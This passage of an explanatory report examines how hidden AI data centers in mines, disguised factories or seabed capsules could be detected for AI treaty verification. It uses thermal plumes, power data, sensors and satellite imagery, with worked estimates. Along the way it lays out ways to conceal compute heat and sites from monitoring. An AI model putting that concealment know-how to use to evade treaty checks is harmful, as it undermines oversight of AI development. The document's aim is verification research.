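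### Two Norwegian mountains and a hill in Guizhou

Several companies openly run data centers inside mountains, and a hidden one might look similar. Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine on a fjord in western Norway. Its halls are 700 metres inside the mountain and 60 metres below sea level, according to *Data mining* (2025), an article in the trade publication DCD. The facility covers 120,000 square metres and had 80 MW of capacity in use in 2025.

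DCD found that Lefdal, seen from outside, blends almost seamlessly into the rock face. Lefdal's chief commercial officer, Mats Andersson, contrasted it with the usual big gray building and said "we're hidden." He also said no local resident had ever complained about it.

The rock provides almost none of the cooling. If the mine's walls, floors and ceilings add up to 400,000 square metres, they would absorb between 3 and 6 MW after a year. Cold water from the fjord provides most of the cooling, taking heat from a freshwater loop through twelve heat exchangers on one level of the mine. Each can handle 7.5 MW, for a total of 90 MW. Seeing the exchangers would give an analyst an excellent estimate of the cooling capacity, but they are all underground. According to ABB, which supplied the site's electrical equipment, the operator does not need high-capacity pumps to lift the water to the exchangers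 because the halls lie below sea level.

The power supply is more revealing. Lefdal connected to the regional 132 kV network in April 2023, with two supplies that it can expand to 200 MW each. At the 900 amperes assumed earlier for a common conductor, one 132 kV circuit carries about 206 MW. An analyst who identified the voltage and counted two circuits would therefore come very close to the intended capacity, but would overestimate present use, since 80 MW is a fifth of what the two expanded supplies could deliver.

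Growth inside the mine is nearly invisible. Each new hall provides 10 to 15 MW, and a customer typically moves in about 12 months after signing. No one has to clear land or put up a roof, so there is no construction sequence like the one that revealed Khazna's delays in Ajman. Equipment still has to arrive by road. Andersson expects future racks to come on skids 6 metres long that weigh about 16 tonnes, but a truck carrying one would look much like any other truck.

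Lefdal wants to send warm water to a proposed salmon hatchery nearby, which would produce six million fish a year and reuse 20 to 25% of the data center's heat. An image could show the hatchery but not the source of its warm water.

Green Mountain's data center on the Norwegian island of Rennesøy is similar. ITPro Today's *Norway's Fjord-Cooled Data Center* describes concrete buildings inside caves on the shore, cooled by fjord water at 8 °C. Business Norway's *Green Mountain carbon neutral data centres have natural cooling* identifies the caves as a former high-security NATO ammunition store. NATO left in 1997, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the municipality later leased the site to Green Mountain.

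Sentinel-2 has taken images only since 2015, so its archive shows none of the digging at Rennesøy. Older pictures would show a military store, so an analyst could date the tunnels correctly and still be wrong about their present use. High-resolution images of the shore can show portals, roads and buildings, but not what is in the caves or how much cold water is flowing in.

The Chinese company Tencent did dig new tunnels, at Gui'an in the southwestern province of Guizhou. DCD's *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* describes state television footage of the work, which showed five entrances in a hill 100 metres high, each about 15 metres high and divided into two floors. The tunnels have about the same area as the 30,000-square-metre hall in the earlier example, but digging them probably produced much less spoil because Tencent also used natural caves.

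*China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that from a distance the finished center looks no different from a natural hill covered in plants. That description fits the tunnels better than the whole site, which covers about 470,000 square metres, more than 15 times the tunnel area. Only a sixth of the center's 300,000 servers are in the tunnels. Zhang's essay *Small and Close or Big and Far Away* (2024) puts all 300,000 in the caverns, but the Xinhua article it cites does not say this.

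A sixth of the servers, or 50,000, would produce 15 to 25 MW of heat in the tunnels if each drew 300 to 500 watts. Tencent expected to cool them with outside air for 70% of the year, which would take 1,200 to 2,000 cubic metres of air a second if the air warmed by 10 °C. Vegetation on the hill doesn't reduce that flow, so the openings where air enters and leaves are the best place to point a thermal camera. The site must have other cooling for the rest of the year, which an analyst could look for near the portals.

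### Geophysical sensors

Instruments on the ground can detect signs of a hidden facility that cameras cannot. Seismic sensors pick up digging and the vibration of large machines, microphones pick up fans, and other instruments measure electromagnetic emissions or small changes in gravity. Intelligence agencies already use these methods to look for underground construction.

Geophysical sensors have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a tool for confirming a suspicion. For example, a tunnel 15 metres across slightly weakens gravity directly above it because rock is missing. At a distance of 100 metres the change is about 64 billionths of normal gravity, which a good portable instrument can measure if the surveyor corrects for the surrounding hills. From a satellite 500 kilometres up, the effect of the entire 450,000-cubic-metre hall would be about two million times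 weaker than that.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that these methods may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction. The hum of large fans is a better sign of a data center than digging is, but mines and road tunnels need fans too. A low vibration reading is weak evidence that a tunnel is empty, because mountings can absorb much of a machine's vibration.

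An analyst would need permission to place sensors near a suspected tunnel, or someone willing to place them secretly. A government that allowed sensors at the entrance might also allow inspectors inside, and they could determine within hours whether the tunnel held a data center.

### How Fordow came to light

The best-known modern case of a secret underground plant is Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain near Qom to enrich uranium. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it on September 25, 2009, four days after Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building a second enrichment plant.

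Commercial satellites photographed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and the IAEA later obtained the images. Independent analysts could have bought similar images at the time, but they publicly identified the site only after the announcement gave its approximate location.

The public record does not make clear whether imagery or other intelligence first drew Western governments' attention to the site. American officials said in 2009 that they had watched it for several years. They said a tunnel at an early stage of construction could have many uses, so they had waited until they were confident this one was for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They did not disclose all their sources. Most likely, images revealed a suspicious tunnel and showed its progress, while other intelligence helped establish its purpose.

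Iran said that the tunnels had begun as general-purpose shelters and that it assigned the site to enrichment only in the second half of 2007. Images alone could not disprove this, because pictures of earlier digging are consistent with it. Stronger evidence against Iran's account came from documents that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, which described an earlier plan to produce weapon-grade uranium at the site.

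Fordow's ventilation shafts remained visible after the digging ended. When American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025, they aimed at two shafts that Iran had tried to cover with concrete in the preceding days. Fordow was designed for only about 3,000 centrifuges, which probably needed no more than a few megawatts. A 100 MW data center in the same mountain would have to release many times as much heat, so its shafts or pipes should be easier to find, although its tunnels would be no easier to interpret.

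Analysts have had more success using thermal images to judge the condition of nuclear sites they already knew about. In the work that Stanford HAI describes, students and professional analysts combined thermal images with optical images and other public evidence, and confirmed that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably running. The researchers describe the visual signs of nuclear weapons work as subtle, often deliberately obscured and different at each site. A secret data center would be hard to identify for similar reasons, and also because the same building could serve ordinary customers.

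### Factories and data centers as cover

Unlike buried equipment, disguised equipment can stand in the open and still mislead observers. An extreme example is Huawei's data center near Tencent's hill, though it was built for show, not secrecy. In 2018, DCD reported plans to put it in natural caves. When Zhang visited in May 2023, it was a replica of an old European town, with terraces of pastel houses and terracotta roofs. The windows were air vents, and the moat was part of the cooling system.

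A classifier trained on large, pale, flat roofs could easily miss the data center disguised as a town. An analyst who looked at where its heat went would have a better chance of finding it. The disguise doesn't change how much air and water the building needs, and almost a million planned servers need far more cooling than any real 30-hectare town.

A real factory is better cover because it already uses power and sheds heat. Suppose a chemical plant's cooling towers remove 300 MW of heat, including 30 MW from computers in one of its buildings. Estimates from the Savannah River method were off by about a fifth in its most favorable tests, which here would be 60 MW. An error that size would hide the computers' heat, even if the analyst knew exactly how much heat the chemical process should produce.

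Koopmanschap and Barten expect power data and images to complement each other, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw a suspicious amount of electricity. This can expose a data center disguised as a warehouse, but at a smelter, smelting would already explain both the power use and what the images show.

An analyst could instead compare the factory's power use with its output. The 800 MW smelter described earlier makes about 1,370 tonnes of aluminum a day, or 55 truckloads of 25 tonnes. If 100 MW went to computers, production would fall by about 170 tonnes a day, or seven truckloads. Satellites that pass once a day could not count trucks that precisely. Customs and sales records might reveal the gap if they were accurate, but a smelter with old equipment could also use an eighth more power than expected.

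Changes over time are more promising. New coolers beside a factory that has added no production equipment would need an explanation. Thermal images taken at different hours can also help if the factory closes at night or on weekends, because computers usually run all the time. They help much less at smelters and chemical plants, which also run continuously.

An existing data center can disguise AI computing because everything visible in an image already has an ordinary explanation. Its owner can replace ordinary servers with AI chips and leave the coolers, generators and substation unchanged, as long as the power stays within the old limits. In Google's Omaha buildings, for example, newer chips could nearly triple the computing capacity without changing the number of fans.

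Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips more than data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, whereas inspectors would have to visit hundreds or thousands of data centers, most of which contain no AI chips. The argument is strong for chips not yet made but weaker for those already sold, some of which have no publicly known owner, so the report also recommends monitoring construction.

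### Why land may be an easier route than the seabed

A government might also consider putting computers under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that this is a much harder way to evade a treaty than using underground or disguised sites on land, mainly because of maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop every half hour. Many repairs require someone to unplug, clean or replace a part, which is simple in a mine but extremely difficult in a sealed capsule on the seabed.

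Construction at sea is also conspicuous. The capsules require specialized shipyards, and only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables such a site would need. Work to convert a mine can pass as ordinary mining. Teague and colleagues think an industrial building is even easier to hide, because its equipment arrives in ordinary shipments and its staff attract no attention. They accept that sites on land may be easier to detect once they are running, but think the difficulty of hiding construction at sea outweighs this.

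The ranking is convincing for disguised buildings, because they need no unusual ships, shipyards or digging. It is less certain for underground sites. Teague and colleagues calculate how much a seabed cluster would warm the surrounding water, but they do not do the same for a mine, where the heat has to leave through a few shafts or pipes. They also group old mines with newly dug cavities, although digging a new cavity leaves far more evidence. They base their comparison on reasoning, without measured detection rates for any of the three routes.

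No one appears to have published a field test that measures how often analysts find underground or disguised data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment among the limitations of their study and call it "under-investigated." Known sites can't be used to estimate the detection rate. The owners of Lefdal, Green Mountain and the Gui'an tunnels advertise them, so no analyst had to find them, and Fordow is famous because its concealment failed. In a modest first test, analysts would examine images of 50 old mines and military tunnels and try to identify the few that contain working data centers, without using the owners' websites.

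## Detecting heat released into rivers, lakes and the sea

Data centers above ground, as well as those inside mountains, can send their heat into water, and those that do can operate without the fans and cooling towers that usually identify them. Water holds much more heat than the same volume of air, so a single pipe 2 metres wide can carry away 200 MW if the water warms by 10 °C.

At a data center that releases its heat into a river, lake or the sea, an analyst may see an intake, a pump house or an outfall on the shore instead of fans. But builders can hide much of this equipment, and power stations, factories and waterworks have it too. A thermal plume is better evidence because it shows that something is producing heat.

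### How much the water warms

How warm the plume is depends on how much water shares the heat:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (water's heat capacity per volume × flow)

Water's heat capacity is about 4.2 million joules per cubic metre per degree. If a data center releases 200 MW into a river that carries 50 cubic metres a second, the rise is

200,000,000 / (4,200,000 × 50) ≈ 0.95 °C

The same heat would warm a river with ten times the flow by only 0.1 °C. If drought cut the smaller river's flow to 10 cubic metres a second, it would warm by almost 5 °C, so a dry summer is a good time to order an image.

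The formula gives the temperature rise after the warm water has mixed with the whole river. For a river 50 metres wide and 2 metres deep that flows at half a metre a second, a standard engineering formula gives a mixing distance of about 8 kilometres if the outfall is at the bank, though bends shorten it. Until the water has mixed, the warm part stays mostly on one side and can be several degrees warmer than the rest, so the best place to look is just downstream of the outfall. A 50-metre river is 14 HotSat-2 pixels wide but only half a Landsat pixel wide, so every Landsat pixel would include some of the bank.

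An analyst can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the heat released, multiplying the temperature rise by the heat capacity of water and the river's flow, which a public gauge may record. If the rise is only 1 °C, an error of half a degree in measuring it changes the estimate by half. The estimate would also include heat from any power station or factory on the same stretch.

### Depth, tides, sun and ice

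Rodgers explains in *Remote Sensing of Power Station Thermal Discharges*, a review of work by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, that water absorbs thermal infrared within about a tenth of a millimetre. A thermal camera therefore measures only the temperature at the water's surface.

Thermal cameras detect warm water more easily from surface outfalls than from deep ones. Warm water is lighter than cold water, so it floats and spreads out in a thin layer that the camera can see. Water from a deep outfall mixes with colder water as it rises. If each cubic metre mixes with nine others on the way up, a 10 °C rise shrinks to 1 °C. In summer the plume may never reach the surface, because it can stop rising when it meets a warmer layer above.

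A plume can also be hard to detect when the cooling water comes from a deep intake, because that water can start out colder than the surface. The fjord water that cools Green Mountain's caves in Norway is at 8 °C. Warming it by 10 °C would bring it to 18 °C, close to the temperature of the sea's surface there in summer. An analyst might then find no warm patch, and in a lake with a warmer surface the discharge could even look cool.

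On a coast, the tide carries the plume back and forth. Rodgers notes that plumes often reach furthest offshore when the tide turns. A satellite that passes every 12 hours images the plume at nearly the same stage of the 12.4-hour tidal cycle from one pass to the next, so it would need about two weeks of clear skies to observe the whole cycle.

The sun warms shallow water faster than deep water, so a sandbank or sheltered cove can look like a discharge. Images taken just before dawn reduce this problem. Rain causes a smaller problem by leaving a layer of fresh water on the surface, and some operators wait an hour or two for it to mix in.

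Ice hides most of the plume but can make the exposed part easier to see. *Remote Technology Sees Through Ice, Snow and Hot Air* describes a Rochester Institute of Technology plan to photograph a power station's frozen cooling lake in Michigan every week from November to April. The hole melted by the warm water would be the only visible clue to the station's output. The researchers also planned to estimate the thickness of the ice and snow from their microwave emissions, because a thick cover keeps heat in the lake.

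An ordinary photograph or a radar image can show a hole in the ice kept open by warm discharge. If open water loses 250 watts per square metre on a winter day, 200 MW of waste heat could keep up to 0.8 square kilometres free of ice, or about 8,000 Sentinel-2 pixels. The true area would be smaller because some of the heat spreads under the ice. A colder spell that doubled the heat loss would halve the area. Rivers and springs also keep patches of water open.

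### What power stations have shown

Analysts have decades of practice detecting heat from power stations. The Central Electricity Generating Board began photographing their plumes in thermal infrared from aircraft in the mid-1960s, to help predict how new stations would affect the sea. According to Rodgers, a station generating 1,000 MW of electricity typically took in 50 cubic metres of seawater a second and warmed it by about 10 °C. By the mixing formula, that is 2,100 MW of heat, about what a steam power station of that size should release.

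Rodgers separates the plume from two other kinds of warmth that appear in the same image:

| Source of warmth | Typical variation | Typical area | Time it takes to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun | Up to 4 °C | 10 by 100 km | 5 to 15 days |
| The plume | Up to 8 °C | 0.25 by 1.5 km | About 6 hours |
| Older discharge, now mixed into the sea | Up to 2 °C | 2 by 15 km | 5 to 15 days |

The board's aircraft took images with pixels about a metre wide and could detect temperature differences of 0.1 °C. Weather satellites, with pixels a kilometre wide, were too coarse to show plumes, but at the largest stations they sometimes showed older discharge that had mixed with the surrounding water. The Landsat satellite launched in 1984 was the first that could produce useful images of the plumes.

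Height also mattered for aircraft. *Remote sensing of thermal plumes at the Savannah River Plant* compares data from two 1981 flights over a South Carolina river. Data taken before dawn from 1,220 metres gave useful measurements of the plumes, but data from 3,500 metres were too coarse for accurate analysis.

Teague and colleagues cite a 2006 study that used weather satellites and Landsat to follow warm water from the Younggwang nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 kilometres. The plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases roughly 12,000 MW of heat, about 60 times as much as a 200 MW data center. It discharges the warm water at the surface from a concentrated point, which is the easiest case for a thermal camera.

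Rodgers's typical station is a better starting point for estimating a data center's plume. A 200 MW data center releases about a tenth as much heat. If its water also leaves 10 °C warmer and the plume's area shrinks in proportion, the plume would cover about 0.04 square kilometres. A plume of that area measuring 80 by 470 metres would be narrower than one Landsat pixel but would cover about 3,000 HotSat-2 pixels. Currents and depth could easily make the area several times larger or smaller. HotSat-1 could measure differences of about 2 °C, so a similar camera should detect the hottest part of such a plume but probably not its edges.

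Free thermal images are still useful for larger discharges. *ECOSTRESS Aquatic Applications*, by Longenecker, Meiseles and colleagues, lists detecting power-plant discharges among the uses of NASA's sensor on the space station. In *Contextualizing Thermal Effluent Impacts in Narragansett Bay Using Landsat-Derived Surface Temperature*, Benoit and Fox-Kemper (2021) used several Landsat satellites to study one power station's effect on the New England bay. Landsat's long archive lets analysts compare the water before and after a discharge begins, which is stronger evidence than a single warm patch.

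### Heat loss from a lake's surface pattern

To calculate the heat a plume carries, an analyst needs to know both its temperature and its flow. Savannah River National Laboratory tested a method that needs neither, based on the contrast between small warm and cool patches on a lake's surface. These patches form as the lake loses heat to the air, because the cooled surface water sinks and warmer water rises to replace it. The faster the lake loses heat, the greater the contrast.

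Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues (2007), in *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, tested a way to estimate heat flux from thermal images of two power-station lakes. They used the standard deviation of surface temperature within each image, after filtering out the broad gradient from the hot end of the lake to the cold end so that only small patches of warmer and cooler water remained. They then corrected for wind, which shrinks the patches and stretches them into streaks.

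| Lake | Waste heat from the station | Area | Images | Correlation with heat loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson, South Carolina | About 1,800 MW | 9.2 km² | 515 | 0.89 |
| Comanche Peak, Texas | About 4,500 MW | 13.3 km² | 660 | 0.77 |

Before the wind correction, the correlation at Lake Robinson was only 0.58. Garrett and colleagues chose the strength of the correction using data from that lake, so Comanche Peak is the fairer test. They suggest that stronger winds explain the lower correlation there.

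The correlations come from a camera on a 6-metre mast on a boat. Villa-Aleman, Salaymeh and colleagues (2007), in *Aerial Measurements of Convection Cell Elements in Heated Lakes*, found a similar relationship in images taken from a helicopter, mostly at 91 and 152 metres. At 100 metres, their cameras had pixels 5 to 14 centimetres wide. Garrett and colleagues found that patches were usually no more than 15 pixels long, which is at most about 2 metres from that height. A HotSat-2 pixel would probably average out a whole patch.

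The method also measures all the heat the lake loses, including heat it absorbed from the sun. Villa-Aleman and colleagues found in February 2007 that the hot end of Lake Robinson was losing heat while the cold end was losing none or gaining it. Comparing the two ends helps separate the station's heat from the effect of the weather, but only when the station's share is large.

This method usually wouldn't be accurate enough to detect a data center's heat. Spread over Lake Robinson, 200 MW is 22 watts per square metre. At a typical contrast, the lines that Garrett and colleagues fitted to the two lakes differ by about 140 watts per square metre, or about 1,300 MW over the whole lake. An analyst who applied one lake's formula to the other could miss several large data centers. A pond of half a square kilometre would be a much better target, because the same 200 MW would add 400 watts per square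 metre.

### Google's seawater-cooled site at Hamina

Google has used seawater to cool a data center at Hamina, on Finland's south coast, for about 15 years. Trellis reported that Google would cool the site, a former paper mill, exclusively with seawater. The site has since adopted a mixture of cooling methods. *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointi* (Vuorela, 2023), an environmental assessment plan for Google's Finnish subsidiary, describes six operating buildings, of which only the first two use once-through cooling. The other four have cooling towers that use seawater, some of which has already passed through building 2. An analyst who measured only the warm plume in the sea would miss the heat that those towers release into the air.

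The site's permit allows it to take 80 million cubic metres of seawater a year and release 2,200 terajoules of heat into the sea. These limits average 2.5 cubic metres a second and 70 MW over the year, though the actual discharge may be well below them. If the site used both limits in full, the water passing through it would warm by about 6.5 °C.

Trellis also reported that Google would mix the warm water with cold so that it returned at around sea temperature. Mixing makes a plume fainter without removing any heat. If the permit counts the cold water too, the site would have to release less than about 11 MW on average to stay within 1 °C of the sea's temperature. That would mean the site either uses a small part of its heat allowance or sometimes returns noticeably warm water.

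Estimating heat from the size of its pipes would give far too high a figure. Vuorela lists two intake pipes 1.6 metres wide and two 2 metres wide, extending up to 270 metres from the shore. At 1.5 metres a second, the four together could carry about 15 cubic metres a second. Warmed by 10 °C, that water would remove 650 MW, more than nine times the permitted average. One of the two pump houses is in the basement of the mill's old power plant, where it would not appear in any image, although a pipe bridge carries its water to the first two buildings.

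No one appears to have published a thermal image of the Hamina plume. A 70 MW discharge, scaled from Rodgers's typical station, would cover little more than one Landsat pixel but about 1,000 HotSat-2 pixels. The bay is no deeper than 8 metres within a kilometre of the site, which limits how far down the warm water can mix. However, the Summanjoki river enters the bay about 500 metres away. Its average flow in 2020 was 8.2 cubic metres a second, three times the permitted intake. River water can be warmer than the sea in spring, so an image might show a plume from the river rather than the data center. The river could also cause a hole in the ice, and the bay had no ice in 2020.

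Some of the discharge may also sink, because the towers evaporate seawater and return the saltier remainder to the sea. In brackish water like that of the eastern Gulf of Finland, doubling the salinity raises the water's density more than a 10 °C rise lowers it. AFRY's *Lämpöpäästön mallinnus merialueella* (2026), a Finnish computer model of a heat discharge at sea, maps changes in both salinity and temperature.

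Even a good series of thermal images might not show Google's Hamina site growing. In 2023 Google planned four more buildings there, cooled by either seawater towers or air, and Vuorela expected the existing sea permit to be enough for them. Computing could therefore increase greatly while the plume stayed the same. Google now also sends some of the site's heat to local homes and businesses. If demand for heating shrinks the plume in winter, an analyst could mistake the change for a fall in computing.

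### Data centers on the seabed

A data-center capsule on the seabed needs no outfall on the shore because it releases its heat directly into the surrounding water. Teague and colleagues judged that evading a treaty would be harder with such sites than with sites on land. They also calculated whether anyone could detect the undersea sites once they were running.

The existing projects are tiny by the standards of AI. Many of the figures come from the companies or the press, without independent checks.

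| Project | In the water | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Natick, California | August to December 2015, at about 11 m | One rack | Very low |
| Microsoft's Natick, Orkney | June 2018 to July 2020, at about 36 m | 864 servers | 0.24 MW |
| Highlander, Hainan | First commercial capsule in 2023, at about 35 m | About 800 servers in two capsules | Unclear |
| Highlander, Shanghai | Operating since May 2026, partly above water | 192 racks | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned |

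Fewer than 1% of the servers in the Orkney capsule failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander is the only one operating seabed data centers commercially. It aims to have 100 capsules at Hainan. Its Shanghai site is powered mainly by an offshore wind farm. Part of the Shanghai structure is above water, so an ordinary satellite photograph could show it.

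Teague and colleagues imagine a much larger cluster, equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips and drawing 150 to 200 MW. They assume 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares at a depth of 35 metres. They compare the warming this would cause with natural variation in sea-surface temperature, which they put at 0.3 to 0.5 °C in the steadier ocean basins.

Their calculation is the river formula with the sea's current supplying the flow:

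temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity per volume × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

If a cluster 100 metres wide releases 200 MW of heat that mixes through 10 metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the temperature rise to 0.3 °C. Coastal currents are usually much faster, so Teague and colleagues conclude that a satellite is unlikely to detect the heat along most open coasts.

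The conclusion is probably right. A standard formula for rising plumes suggests that the warm water from a single 2 MW capsule would be only about 0.15 °C warmer than its surroundings after rising 30 metres in still water. The comparison with natural variation is less certain. An analyst would see variation between neighboring patches of coastal water, which may differ from variation across an ocean basin. A cluster also stays in one place, so averaging many images could reveal a difference too small to see in one. If the water varied randomly by 0.5 °C from image to image, about 100 clear images would reveal a steady rise of 0.15 °C. Landsat would need several years to collect them, and the current would have to keep carrying the warm water in the same direction.

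Heat builds up in calm water, so it is hardest to hide there, even if a calm inlet seems a convenient place to hide the computers themselves. Teague and colleagues consider a 150 MW cluster, 300 metres wide, in a lake or sheltered inlet where the water moves at only 5 millimetres a second. They calculate that the water would warm by about 0.7 °C if the heat mixes down to 35 metres, or by 2.4 °C if it stays in the top 10 metres, as it might in summer. With 200 MW and their narrowest layout, the same formula gives almost 10 °C, though in practice the warm water would spread sideways long before it got that hot.

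HotSat-2's images are sharp, but if the satellite is no more sensitive than HotSat-1, a rise of 0.3 °C is far too small to see in a single pixel. Averaging the 1,400 or more pixels above a cluster would reduce the camera's random noise but not the natural differences in the water. Teague and colleagues also point out that HotSat-2 measures mid-wave infrared, while satellites that measure absolute sea temperature compare two long-wave channels, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for water vapor. This matters less than sensitivity, and less than they suggest, because an analyst looking for a plume needs only the difference between neighboring patches of water.

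### Sound, ships and shipyards

Sound carries farther through water than heat does. A cluster that receives alternating current from the shore needs transformers, which hum at twice the frequency of the supply, or 100 to 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate the hum at 127 to 147 decibels at one metre, on the scale used for underwater sound, and expect a sensor to detect it from 5 to 20 kilometres away.

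A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so the sensor would normally have to be inside them. The US Navy's long-range listening network relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, so a cluster in shallow water would be mostly out of its reach. A ship or aircraft could instead drop a sonobuoy, which is a floating microphone. Teague and colleagues describe a model that lasts up to eight hours, and two of them together can locate a sound.

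A hum alone does not identify a data center, because ships' generators, pumping stations and wind farms produce similar tones. In the figures Teague and colleagues use, a single offshore wind turbine, at about 156 decibels, is louder than their whole cluster. A wind farm beside a cluster, as at Highlander's site near Shanghai, would both supply it with power and make its sound hard to distinguish. Confirming a find would probably require sending an underwater drone to scan the seabed with sonar, which an alert government could detect.

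Teague and colleagues describe all the calculations in this table as order-of-magnitude estimates:

| Quantity | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the cluster | 2 MW capsules, 15 to 30 m apart | 1.7 to 9 hectares |
| Slowest current that hides the heat | 200 MW, 100 m wide, 10 m mixing depth, 0.3 °C limit | 0.17 m per second |
| Rise in calm water | 150 MW, 300 m wide, 35 or 10 m mixing depth | 0.7 or 2.4 °C |
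| Loudness | Noise of transformers on land, adjusted for water and the hull | 127 to 147 decibels, give or take 15 |
| Range of detection | Typical shipping noise, simple model of shallow water | 3 to 60 km by formula, 5 to 20 km more realistic |

The stronger evidence comes from the surface. Ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions by radio, and radar satellites can still detect a ship that switches off its transmitter. Analysts already combine the two kinds of data to catch illegal fishing and sanctions evasion. Unless the power comes from turbines at sea, the cable should also start at a coastal substation with a supply of 150 MW or more and no obvious customer.

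The argument about shipyards is weaker. Teague and colleagues say that only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and they assume that 20 to 30 yards worldwide could make the strong steel hulls that sealed capsules need. But a capsule filled with liquid at the same pressure as the sea doesn't need such a strong hull. Their estimate of the hum focuses on equipment that the liquid-filled design would use, partly because reviewers doubted that anyone would train a leading AI model in sealed capsules. If the reviewers are right, ordinary factories might be able to build the capsules, and watching submarine yards would reveal little.

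Satellites would also miss a cable that a government laid before monitoring began, or one that looked like part of a commercial project. Maintenance could still reveal the site. Subsea Cloud, an American company, claims that it can retrieve one of its capsules in 4 to 16 hours, which is long enough for a satellite to photograph the crane barge above it. Repeated visits to an empty patch of sea would be hard to explain. A government could reduce these visits by installing many spare servers and connections and leaving broken ones in place, but it would need more capsules and chips for the same amount of computing.

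## How much confidence a monitoring program could give

An investor can still follow the industry after missing one data center in twenty, but missing just one might badly mislead a government checking a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of such a treaty. The treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025.

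The treaty's members would have to search for undeclared computers, which Teague and colleagues call "dark compute". Satellites can help, but how much they help depends on the size of the site and how hard its owner tries to hide it.

### Proposals that include satellites

An early proposal, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), called infrared images "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because the heat from computers is difficult to mask. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, rated detection with ordinary satellite images as highly feasible in less than a year. Scher and colleagues added that sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents generally have distinctive thermal signatures. They consider satellite and aerial images very useful for finding sites of that size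 in another country, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100.

The feasibility rating is clearly right, since Epoch AI and others already find data centers in satellite images. But it only covers how soon a government could start looking, and doesn't measure how many data centers the government would miss.

Thermal images are much better for checking a suspected site than for finding one. HotSat-2 can pick out warm coolers, but each scene covers only about 16 square kilometres, so the contiguous United States would take around 500,000 scenes. Landsat covers the whole country for free, but its pixels are too coarse to show a site's coolers clearly. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide the heat, including building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

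Much of the optimism about verifying AI treaties depends on methods other than satellite and aerial observation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but one scheme it describes needs special hardware inside the buildings. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six main layers of verification, including security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and whistleblower programs. They list satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to these layers.

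### Limits at 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible evidence weakens as a site gets smaller. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, less than the 1.4 kilowatts that an H100 needs with its server and network. The last column of the table, from Scher and colleagues, shows how quickly each site could reach the training limit in their draft treaty.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time to reach the training limit |
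|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings | 117 days |

The cooling equipment is unusual for the size of the building only at 10 MW. At 100 kW, the computers fit inside a 12-metre shipping container, and the condensers look like those of the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings.

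The difference between 10 MW and 1 MW sites may be less sharp than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. They expect a 10 MW site to have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but some of the largest AI data centers use air-cooled equipment. A 10 MW site could use six to ten air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals. That many chillers would look odd beside a small building, but the owner could put the computers in a larger building.

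The 10 MW figure also rests on one small test of Joshua Clymer's classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten note that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect.

Electricity records are little help with small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 MW, and many hospitals and cold-storage warehouses also draw that much power around the clock. A 100 kW site would be one of millions of similar customers in the United States alone.

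These limits matter because a small site could still break the treaty. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the draft's training limit in 12 days. In that time, an analyst ordering weekly thermal images would get only one or two. Scher and colleagues therefore plan to rely on other evidence for small sites, such as mandatory reports and sales records. Under their timetable, monitoring would start on the first day for sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100.

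Detection will get harder as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a rise in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, or about tenfold in five years. Computing that needs 10 MW today would then need only 1 MW, and its cooling equipment would no longer stand out.

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Sales records set only a loose upper limit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and a single site holding them all would need about a gigawatt.

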